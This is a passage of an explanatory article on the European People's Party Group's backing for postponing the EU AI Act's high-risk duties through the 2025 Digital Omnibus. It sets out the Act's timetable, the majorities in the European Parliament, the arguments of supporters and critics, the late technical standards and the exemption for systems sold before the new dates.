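# The EPP Group's support for delaying the AI Act and for the Digital Omnibus

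## The AI Act, the EPP Group and the Commission's plan to simplify digital law

The European People's Party (EPP) Group is the largest group in the European Parliament and is centre-right. In 2025 its members called for a pause in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. That November the group welcomed the Digital Omnibus, a package of European Commission proposals to change several digital laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The changes to the GDPR were still before the Parliament in December 2026.

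### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to its first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), the Act aims to set uniform rules across the single market, widen the use of trustworthy AI, support innovation, and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued.

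The AI Act's requirements depend on what an AI system is used for. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and treating them worse for it) and manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. High-risk systems are allowed but face the strictest requirements. Chatbots and image generators have lighter transparency requirements, under which users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine or looking at its output. Most other software that uses AI, such as spam filters, has almost no requirements under the Act. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that companies use to build chatbots and many other products.

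A system can count as high-risk for either of two reasons. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and a stand-alone system for one of these uses is normally high-risk. Annex I lists existing EU product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and toys. AI that is a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, is high-risk if the product already needs a check by an outside body. In both cases the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and ensure appropriate accuracy and cybersecurity. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

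These duties were to start in stages. Under the original Article 113, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, the bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were to apply from the general start date of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems in products from 2 August 2027. When the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, the bans and the rules for general-purpose models already applied, but the high-risk duties had not yet started.

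Companies had difficulty preparing for those duties because the duties are general. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail on how to test, document or supervise a system, but in November 2025 those for high-risk systems were not ready. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, draw them up at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which follows it meets the duties it covers. Without a standard, a company has to work out its own method and be ready to defend it. Providers of certain biometric systems must also use an outside assessor unless they have fully applied harmonised standards, in which case they may assess their own systems.

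### The EPP Group and its vote for the Act

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit by political group rather than by country. A group needs at least 23 members from seven countries, according to the University of Navarra's *The fragmentation of the European Parliament after the 2024 elections*. The EPP Group describes itself as the Parliament's largest and oldest. It is distinct from the European People's Party, the alliance of national parties behind it, whose members include Germany's Christian Democrats and Spain's People's Party. *The Political Groups*, a guide from electionseuropeennes.eu, explains that MEPs join national parties, which in turn join the European party. It also lists the German MEP Manfred Weber as the group's chair in June 2024.

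The previous Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, and the EPP Group was almost unanimous. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists 153 of the group's members in favour, one against and four abstaining. HowTheyVote.eu's page on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, shows that another 20 did not vote. Markus Ferber voted against, and Marlene Mortler, Angelika Niebler, Sara Skyttedal and Jörgen Warborn abstained. Monika Hohlmeier was recorded as voting in favour but afterwards registered that she had meant to abstain, which did not change the result.

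Centre-left and liberal members supported the Act at similar rates, and the Left was the only group in which most of those voting opposed it. Several of the people most closely involved in changing the Act's timetable had voted for the original. Weber was among the 153, as were Henna Virkkunen, who by November 2025 was the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of digital policy, and Arba Kokalari, who later led the Parliament's work on the AI part of the omnibus with a liberal colleague.

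### How a proposal becomes law

The Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the 27 member states, must then both approve the same text.

In the Parliament, a proposal goes first to one or more committees. The committee in charge appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position and later leads its negotiators. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs, who follow the proposal and negotiate over the draft for them. Committee members table amendments and vote on a report, and the plenary, meaning all MEPs, then decides whether that report becomes the Parliament's negotiating mandate. Meanwhile, the Council settles its own position. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet behind closed doors in a trilogue. If they reach a deal, the plenary and the Council hold final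 votes on it. The plenary normally votes on the deal as a whole, but a group can ask for a vote on amendments instead, under a rule cited in the Council of the European Union's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The AI Act took more than three years to go through these steps. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position in December 2022, Parliament's plenary adopted its own in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that the last round of talks had lasted more than 37 hours and that the two committees in charge backed the deal by 71 votes to 8 in February 2024. The plenary approved it in March and the Council in May.

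Lawmakers had far less time for the omnibus. To postpone duties due on 2 August 2026, the law had to be in force before that day, a little over eight months after the Commission's proposal. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for MEPs by the Parliament's research service, calls the time pressure significant. The Parliament gave the AI proposal jointly to the two committees that had handled the AI Act, Internal Market and Civil Liberties, so it had two rapporteurs, Kokalari for the EPP Group and the Irish member Michael McNamara for the liberal Renew Europe group.

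### Where the majorities are

The EPP Group began the current term in July 2024 with 188 of 720 seats, according to the European Parliament's official results. It has lost a few since. The table shows the seats on 3 December 2026, ordered from left to right across the chamber, according to Müller (2026), *European Parliament seat projection (December 2026)*.

| Group | Politics | Seats |
|---|---|---|
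| The Left | left | 45 |
| Greens/EFA | greens and regionalists | 53 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | centre-left | 135 |
| Renew Europe | liberal | 78 |
| EPP Group | centre-right | 185 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | national-conservative | 84 |
| Patriots for Europe (PfE) | far right | 86 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | far right | 27 |
| Non-attached members | mixed | 27 |

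If every member votes, a majority takes 361 votes, and the EPP Group has 185. The Socialists would bring it to 320, and adding Renew would bring it to 398. To its right, the ECR and the Patriots would bring it to 355, six short of a majority, and adding Europe of Sovereign Nations would bring it to 382.

So if every member votes, the EPP Group needs all three groups to its right to win without the centre-left. It usually needs fewer votes than that, because the Parliament decides most questions by a majority of the votes cast, and some members are always absent or abstain. In January 2026, for example, MEPs voted by 334 to 324 to refer the EU's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur to the EU's Court of Justice. With a similar turnout, 355 votes would be more than enough. Neither side can easily win without the EPP Group, since the groups to its left hold 311 seats and those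 to its right, together with the non-attached members, hold 224.

*The Centre Is Holding* (2026), by the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (Sieps), analysed 5,282 roll-call votes from July 2024 to June 2026 and found that the EPP Group still worked mainly with the Socialists and Renew, and often with the Greens. But the possibility of forming majorities with parties to its right gave it more leverage over those partners, especially on environmental rules, migration and business policy. Even when no right-wing majority forms, a Socialist negotiator who knows that the EPP Group might find its votes elsewhere has a reason to settle for less. This leverage has limits, because Sieps also found the radical right fragmented and unreliable as a partner.

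Relations among the centrist groups have since worsened. On 25 November 2026, the Socialists and Renew suspended talks with the EPP Group on a coalition to last until the 2029 elections because the EPP Group had again sided with the far right, as Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026) reported.

### What the Commission proposed in November 2025

The Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 consists of two proposals, which went through the Parliament separately. The AI omnibus amends the AI Act, and the data omnibus amends the GDPR, the rules on electronic privacy and several other laws on data and cybersecurity.

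The main change in the AI omnibus was a "stop the clock" measure, the Brussels term for postponing the dates on which a law's duties start. Niestadt sets out how it would have worked. The Commission would first confirm that harmonised standards or other compliance tools were available. High-risk duties would start six months after that decision for the stand-alone systems of Annex III, and twelve months after it for AI in the products of Annex I. If the decision was late or never came, the duties would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for products. Had the Commission confirmed the tools on 1 March 2027, for example, an AI system for hiring would have had to comply from 1 September 2027 and a medical device from 1 March 2028. The longest possible delay was 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. (The law as adopted has fixed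 dates and no such condition.)

Besides the delay, the proposal would end the requirement that companies that develop or use AI make sure their staff understand it. The Commission and the member states would promote such knowledge instead. Providers would not have to enter a system in the EU's public database if they judged that it was not high-risk because it did only a narrow or procedural task. The Act's relief for small and medium-sized companies, such as simpler documentation, would extend to "small mid-caps", which *EU Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, defines as firms with up to 750 employees or €150 million in turnover. Providers of generative AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 would get six more months before they had to mark the systems' output as AI-made. The Commission's AI Office would supervise AI built into very large online platforms and search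 engines, as well as systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

The Commission estimated that all this could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half, €222.75 million, would come from the change to the rules on staff knowledge, and between €68 million and €204 million would come from the new timetable.

The data omnibus begins with the definition of personal data, the only data the GDPR covers. Under the proposal, information would be personal for a given organisation only if that organisation could identify the individual by means it was reasonably likely to use. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes, kept the key and sent the records to a research company, the records would remain personal data for the hospital but not for the company, provided the company had no realistic way to identify the patients. Sidley describes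 this reading as consistent with recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

Two more changes concern AI directly. The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as the person's consent or the organisation's "legitimate interest", which the organisation must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The data omnibus would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems. They would have to limit the data they use and assess the risks, and anyone could object to the use of their data without giving a reason.

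The GDPR forbids the use of sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or sexual orientation, outside a list of exceptions. The proposal would allow companies to process such data where it turns up incidentally in the development of an AI system, subject to safeguards. It would also permit wider use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI, and the AI omnibus had a matching clause.

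The rules on cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a visitor's device, would move from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR wherever personal data are involved. A site could not ask a visitor for consent again for at least six months after a refusal, or for the same purpose once the visitor had consented. Some uses, including security and aggregate counts of a site's audience, would not need consent.

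The proposal would also give organisations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to the authorities, and require them to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. Organisations could refuse a person's request to see their own data if the person wanted it for a purpose other than protecting that data. Outside the GDPR, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the proposal would merge three data laws into a fourth, the Data Act, and create a single point where companies report cybersecurity incidents under several EU laws.

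## What the EPP Group asked for in 2025, and who agreed

Individual EPP members began calling for a pause in the AI Act in June 2025, but the group's position paper of October 2025 did not ask for one. In November the group welcomed the Digital Omnibus, which included a delay, and in March 2026 it said it would vote for one. By then several governments and much of industry had been asking for a delay for months.

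### What members said before the group took a position

At a meeting in Berlin in January 2025, leaders of the European People's Party were already calling for a two-year hold on certain recently adopted EU rules and for less bureaucracy, according to Agence Europe's *EPP party calls for a two-year hold on implementation*. Their declaration came from the party rather than its group in the Parliament.

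Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member, was the group's clearest early advocate of pausing the AI Act. She sat in a working group that monitored how the Act was put into practice. On 12 June 2025 she told a London conference that the EU should suspend the upcoming parts of the Act, as Hersey reported in *Pause EU AI Act implementation and fix 'bad' code of practice* (2025). She objected to the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document meant to show their makers how to comply. She said the drafts were more complicated than the law itself and went beyond its scope. The rules for these models were due to start on 2 August, about seven weeks later, and moving that date would have required a new law.

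Later that month she made a narrower demand. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* quotes her as saying that the EU should "stop the clock for certain parts" of the Act if the technical standards were late. Her argument was now about the standards rather than the code. The standards matter mainly for high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems were then more than a year from taking effect. The Digital Omnibus later took up this demand, but the rules for general-purpose models started on time.

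Other EPP members saw the matter differently. Aura Salla, from Finland, thought a short delay might help the EU to "get our act together", but she stressed that companies also needed legal stability, according to MLex's *AI Act pause should not hinder legal stability, EU lawmaker says*. In March 2025 Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had worked on the original Act, and his former EPP colleague Deirdre Clune signed a letter to Virkkunen at the Commission (Benifei, Artigas and colleagues, 2025). It urged her to reject any code that failed to protect society from systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Within three months of the letter, another EPP member called the drafts of the code excessive.

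Voss's head of office, Kai Zenner, warned against treating a few vocal members as the voice of the whole Parliament. He also told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that the worst outcome would be for the EU to seem ready to give up its plans at the first opposition, as Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. In *Don't abandon our values*, Zenner argued that the EU should keep to its plans, and said the views were his own and not the group's. But in a passage that Biometric Update quoted, he wrote that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative", though he said this was not the same as deregulation.

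### The position paper of October 2025

In its position paper on digital policy of 7 October 2025, the EPP Group (2025) named overregulation as one of the main obstacles for European companies that want to develop and expand digital products. It called for the rapid adoption of a "comprehensive digital omnibus package" to cut red tape, remove overlaps and contradictions between laws, and extend the relief for small and medium-sized firms to small mid-caps.

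The paper urges the Commission to revise its strategy for implementing the AI Act and to say clearly when technical standards and guidelines will arrive, but it does not ask for the Act to be postponed. It also asks for the Commission's AI Office to have autonomy in its decisions and to be ready to enforce the Act and help companies comply. It calls for "robust enforcement" of the Act, alongside the Digital Services Act, to make social media algorithms more transparent, and for at least twice the staff and money for the Commission units that implement digital laws.

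In early October, nobody outside the Commission could be sure that the omnibus would include a delay, so supporting the omnibus did not yet mean supporting a delay. Two weeks earlier, a Commission official had told members of the Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table".

The paper's proposals on the GDPR were bolder. The group wanted the Commission to address uneven enforcement and conflicting interpretations across member states, and to assess a modernised law that took more account of risk. Under such a law, a bakery would have lighter duties for its customer list than a hospital would for its patient records. The group also wanted to adjust the legal grounds for processing personal data to suit "the needs of EU businesses for innovation", and asked the Commission to consider a "GDPR-light" for small and medium-sized firms. Six weeks later, the data omnibus took up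 part of this by proposing to confirm that companies could rely on legitimate interest to train AI.

The group wanted lighter duties for European companies, but other parts of the paper would add rules for large platforms and foreign suppliers. The group proposed that children under 16 need a parent's consent to register on social media, and it wanted a complete ban on high-risk foreign devices and technologies. It also asked the Commission to examine whether AI services should fall under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

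### From a welcome to an open call for delay

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The same day, the EPP Group's *Simplify EU digital rules to boost innovation* (2025) called the package a "critical boost" for Europe's industrial competitiveness. Eva Maydell, a group spokeswoman on industry, argued that laws should fit together like a jigsaw, without overlaps. "Every euro spent ticking a box is a euro not spent on innovation", she said. Lena Düpont, its spokeswoman on home affairs, said the changes to data law would clarify what counts as personal data and how companies could responsibly use data to train AI.

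In the statement, the group said it was "ready to update" the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and the AI Act, and urged the Parliament and the Council to adopt the package quickly. The statement did not mention the delay, but the delay was the main change to the AI Act, so urging quick adoption amounted to supporting the delay.

Kokalari took a formal position before the group did. She and Michael McNamara, from the liberal group, became the Parliament's rapporteurs on the AI omnibus on 21 January 2026. In their draft report, they called a postponement "necessary" because standards, guidelines and the arrangements for supervising and assessing systems were all late, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*.

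By 18 March 2026, the day of the committee vote, the EPP Group had announced in *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026) that it would vote "to delay and simplify" the rules so that companies could prepare better and face fewer overlapping requirements. When negotiators reached a deal in May, Kokalari said in the EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026) that the group's biggest priority was more time for companies and less red tape.

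### The case for a delay

The simplest argument for delay is that companies could not reasonably follow rules whose technical details did not exist. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, made this argument in October 2025, when her country chaired the Council's meetings. She said companies lacked the right guidelines and standards, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?" She blamed the authorities, saying "It's our fault if we're not ready", as Stieffatre reported in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

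For example, the Act would require a company that sells software for screening job applicants to check its training data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Without a standard, the company would have to choose its own tests, pay for them and hope that a regulator accepted them. If a standard with different tests appeared a year later, the company might have to do the work again. A start-up would find it harder than a large company to absorb that cost and pay lawyers to defend its choices.

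Some people who supported the Act accepted this argument. Zenner told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the law's deadlines left too little time for technical standards. Niestadt lists delays in both publishing standards and naming national authorities, so companies in some countries might not have known which regulator to ask.

This argument justifies a delay only until the standards are ready and companies have had time to apply them. It does not justify weakening the duties or delaying rules that do not depend on standards.

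The group's second argument, about overlap, concerns the duties themselves. A medical device that uses AI must already satisfy the EU's law on medical devices, and the AI Act adds its high-risk duties to those requirements. In the EPP Group's March statement, Voss argued for "fewer overlapping rules and lower costs for companies". The group wanted existing industry rules to apply instead, so that a business dealt with one framework per product. The strongest version of the argument is that if a manufacturer has already tested for a risk, documenting it again costs money without making the device safer. That holds only where the product law covers the same risk. A delay alone would not solve the problem, since the duplicate duties would still apply from the new date.

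The best-known advocate of the argument about investment is Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped much of the Commission's programme. In a speech in Brussels on 16 September 2025 (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*), he said that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three. He added that only about 10% of European manufacturing firms used AI, even though European companies held more than half the world market in industrial automation. In the March statement, Kokalari argued for the EPP Group that rules that were too strict or too unclear might discourage companies from adding useful AI features even when these were safe.

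Draghi's figures show that Europe was behind, but not that the AI Act was the reason. In September 2025 the high-risk duties had not started, so they could only have held back companies that were anticipating them. Draghi gave other causes, including gas prices nearly four times as high as in the United States and the difficulty of raising money and trading across 27 national systems. His most direct figure on regulation was about the GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. That figure supports the group's case for reforming data law more than its case for delaying the AI Act.

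### Governments and companies that wanted a delay

Governments had begun the public debate a few days before Kokalari's speech, at a meeting of ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025. Poland, which then chaired the Council's meetings, promoted a stop-the-clock measure for certain parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Its state secretary for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, asked for a plan first, and VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out* quotes him as saying that "delaying deadlines alone is not the way". Czechia wanted two more years for everything not yet in force. Germany was open to an extension, and Spain warned that simplification must not turn into deregulation, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (2025).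 The Spanish minister said, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks".

Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson, who leads Kokalari's Moderate Party, then became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He called it confusing that the Act would take effect without common standards. In July he wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to ask for a grace period in the coming package, as MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) later reported. By October, Denmark, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported a partial pause, according to Stieffatre.

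France and Germany gave their backing on 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal. France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, said that the Act came with too many uncertainties and that Europe should not hinder its companies while the United States and China were ahead. Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, went further, preferring to build products first and then look seriously at whether they were safe. He called this approach "learn-by-mistakes", as Armangau and Genovese reported in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025). Draghi had likewise wanted enforcement to be based on the risks that models had demonstrated. Both positions challenge the design of the Act, which requires companies to address the risks of high-risk systems before selling them. Denmark's argument for a pause did not challenge that design, because it was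 based on the missing standards.

The governments that supported a delay were led by both EPP and non-EPP politicians. EPP parties held the prime minister's or chancellor's office in Sweden, Poland, Germany, Finland and Portugal. Denmark and Lithuania had Social Democratic prime ministers, Czechia's prime minister came from a party in the ECR group, and France had a liberal president. Spain, the most sceptical government at the June meeting, had a Socialist prime minister.

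Industry generally asked for more than the governments did. On 26 June CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called on EU leaders to halt the Act's implementation until the missing pieces were in place, as Stieffatre reported in *'AI Act'*. A week later nearly 50 chief executives of European companies, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They wrote that the rules endangered both new European AI companies and "the ability of all industries to deploy AI" at the scale needed to compete, as quoted in The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. Like Kokalari, they complained that the code of practice went beyond the law,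 according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

The table compares the main demands that had a stated scope and length with what the Commission eventually proposed.

| Who | When | Duties to postpone | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | June 2025 | all those not yet in force | two years | Andrews |
| CCIA Europe | June 2025 | the Act's implementation in general | until the missing elements were in place | Stieffatre |
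| Chief executives | July 2025 | general-purpose models and high-risk systems | two years | Agence Europe |
| Mario Draghi | September 2025 | high-risk systems | until the drawbacks were better understood | Draghi |
| European Commission | November 2025 | high-risk systems | at most 16 months (stand-alone) or 12 months (in products) | Niestadt |

The Commission offered less than the chief executives had wanted. CCIA, which represents large technology companies, welcomed the delay but asked for "bolder" action, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). CCIA wanted the EU to raise the computing power threshold above which a general-purpose model counts as a possible "systemic risk" and has to meet extra duties. It also objected to the way the Act applies EU copyright rules to work done outside the EU.

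Other business associations worried that the delay would crowd out other reforms. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents digital industries in Brussels, argued that legislators could not properly negotiate reforms "under the threat that any change would lose the delay", and that passing the omnibus only to gain time would put off the real reforms. It also complained that the data omnibus debate centred on the GDPR and electronic privacy and neglected the heavier burdens that the Data Act and cybersecurity law place on industry. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* proposed postponing the deadlines in a short separate law, as the EU had done with its rules on sustainability reporting. Lawmakers could then have debated the rest without the August deadline.

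### How the Commission came round to a delay

According to Andrews, Virkkunen had already said at the June ministers' meeting that the EU "should not rule out" a later start for parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late. She added that the discussion itself was creating uncertainty and had made companies less willing to engage. Kokalari set nearly the same condition for a delay later that month.

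The Commission's public line hardened on 4 July, the day after the chief executives' letter, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, according to the IAPP. The existing deadlines were law, and the next was four weeks away. McNamara, who later became co-rapporteur with Kokalari, said around the same time that he found a delay acceptable but feared that a long one would deprive the Act of the momentum it needed to work.

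In September the Commission was still resisting a delay, though in more careful words. Its official Yvo Volman told the Parliament's Civil Liberties committee on 22 September that there would be no "overall moratorium" (Kroet, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025), which left room for a partial one. Eight days later Teresa Ribera, the Spanish Socialist in charge of competition policy at the Commission, said she did not support stopping the clock on EU laws (CADE, *European competition chief says she does not support 'stop-the-clock' moves*). In early November the Commission confirmed that "a reflection" on possible delays was under way (The Express Tribune, *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure*, 2025), and less than two weeks later it proposed the delay.

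According to Euronews, the Commission said it made the change because member states had been slow to implement the Act and companies needed time to adapt to complex rules. The Commission was also under pressure from European governments and companies, and from the Trump administration. Kroet noted that the administration had pushed the EU to soften its approach to large technology companies, and that in August Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American firms.

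Neither party membership nor the EPP Group's October paper can by itself explain why the Commission proposed a pause in November after ruling one out in July. Virkkunen and von der Leyen both come from EPP parties, Finland's National Coalition Party and Germany's Christian Democratic Union respectively, and Virkkunen sat in the EPP Group until 2024, but they already had these ties in July. The October paper did not ask for a delay.

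## The case against the changes, and what the evidence shows

A draft of the Digital Omnibus leaked before the Commission published it, so the first objections came in the second week of November 2025. The Socialists, the Greens and the Left objected to the changes to both the AI Act and the GDPR. The liberal Renew group accepted simplification in principle and objected mainly to the draft's changes to the GDPR.

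### The opponents' letters

The Socialists opposed the delay most firmly. On 11 November, six of their members wrote to Virkkunen that the group "firmly opposes any delay or 'stop the clock'" (S&D, *Safeguarding Europe's Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus*, 2025). The six included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs on the original AI Act. They argued that a delay would create legal uncertainty and expose people to the harms the Act was meant to prevent. They also objected that the Commission was amending the law before it was fully in force and without first assessing the facts. They wanted the Commission to get the standards and guidance finished quickly instead, and were willing to consider streamlining that removed unnecessary overlap.

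The Greens wrote that the Commission's plans went "well beyond technical simplifications", as Stieffatre reported in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan*. They also thought weaker digital laws would leave Europe more dependent on foreign technology. Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the Left, planned a written question about the influence of US technology lobbies on the package, with about thirty co-signatories from the Left, the Greens and the Socialists.

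Five Renew members, including the group's chair, Valérie Hayer, wrote to the Commission on 12 November asking it to withdraw the points that conflicted with fundamental rights and privacy. They also urged it not to weaken the supervision of the riskiest AI systems. According to *Digital Omnibus* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2025), once the package was published, Renew welcomed the single point for reporting cybersecurity incidents and the merger of the laws on non-personal data. The leaked draft would have limited the protection of sensitive data to data that directly revealed something such as a person's religion or health, excluding what a company inferred. The Commission dropped that change before publication, and Renew credited its own letter.

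Campaigners rejected the package outright. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, objected in *Commission's Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025) that the Commission was delaying the high-risk duties "without a clear timeline". The adopted law met that objection by setting fixed dates. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb called the GDPR proposals "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*.

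### The missing standards

The standards were late, as supporters of a delay said. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to start. By September 2025, the drafting committee expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of 2026.

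To speed up the work, the standards bodies asked in October 2025 for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well, which meant that comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version. Even so, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target. The Socialists' alternative of finishing the standards quickly would therefore probably not have worked in time for August.

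The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, three weeks before the original start date, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come when the Estonian standards body, EVS, presented EN 18286 in August in *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026). Each standard must also pass a Commission review before companies that follow it are presumed to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed, according to the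 European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Most companies could have complied despite the late standards by using their own methods. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the delays had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected" and risked a significant rise in costs. That is a weaker claim than the Danish minister's suggestion that companies could not comply. Her suggestion came closest to being true for biometric systems that needed an outside assessor if there were no standards, because member states were also late in setting up the arrangements for assessment.

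The evidence supports some delay to the technical duties, but lawmakers postponed other duties too. One requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, which takes no technical standard. Another, in Article 27, requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The Socialists called this duty a red line. Those bodies and companies would need information from the provider to do the assessment well, but they could have started it without a European standard.

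### Systems sold before the new date

Some systems will escape the high-risk duties altogether because of the delay. Under Article 111 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its design changes significantly after that date. The original Act had the same exemption, but the delay moved the cut-off for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

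Suppose that on 1 June 2027 a company starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply with the Act's high-risk duties from the first sale, but under the new one, it and the private employers that use it are exempt. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that once one unit of a model has lawfully gone on sale before the cut-off, the provider can keep selling that model under the exemption as long as its design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy the tool in 2029 and have no high-risk duties, while a competing provider that launched a similar tool in January 2028 would have to comply in full.

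The exemption ends if the provider significantly changes the design. Public authorities have a separate deadline, so if a city council used the tool to hire staff, the council and the provider would have to comply by 2 August 2030. Other rules apply throughout, including the GDPR, the laws against discrimination at work and the AI Act's bans.

In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called the exemption "a loophole" and said the delay gave companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, since those face the most requirements. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said a hiring system sold before the cut-off could stay outside the law indefinitely.

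The critics are right about how the law works, but the number of systems that stay exempt will depend on how often providers redesign them. Companies update most software often, and a product left unchanged from 2027 may sell badly by 2030. But not every update is a significant design change, and a provider that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to describe its updates as minor. Lawmakers could have moved the start date and still required older systems to comply by a later deadline, as they did for public authorities.

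### Overlap with product safety law

Some also objected to the EPP Group's argument that a manufacturer should not have to satisfy two laws for one product. Lagodinsky told Soares that existing product laws had no safeguards specific to AI, and that a company working in several sectors would face different requirements in each. Caroli gave the example of a doll with a built-in chatbot that tells a child to do something harmful. If toys came only under toy safety law, she said, nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until lawmakers had added AI rules to that law. Michael McNamara, the Renew co-rapporteur, accepted that overlapping rules were hard for companies to manage, but warned that moving AI into sectoral laws could delay the standards in those sectors and turn out to be deregulation.

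The original Act already dealt with part of the problem by letting manufacturers fold the AI checks into the risk and quality management they do under product law, instead of running two separate systems. The adopted law describes the Act as covering risks that product laws do not, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the model. But it also says that some product laws may protect people just as well, and it lets the Commission limit the Act's duties where they do. The group's general argument therefore does not settle whether two rules duplicate each other, which has to be decided product by product.

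### The definition of personal data

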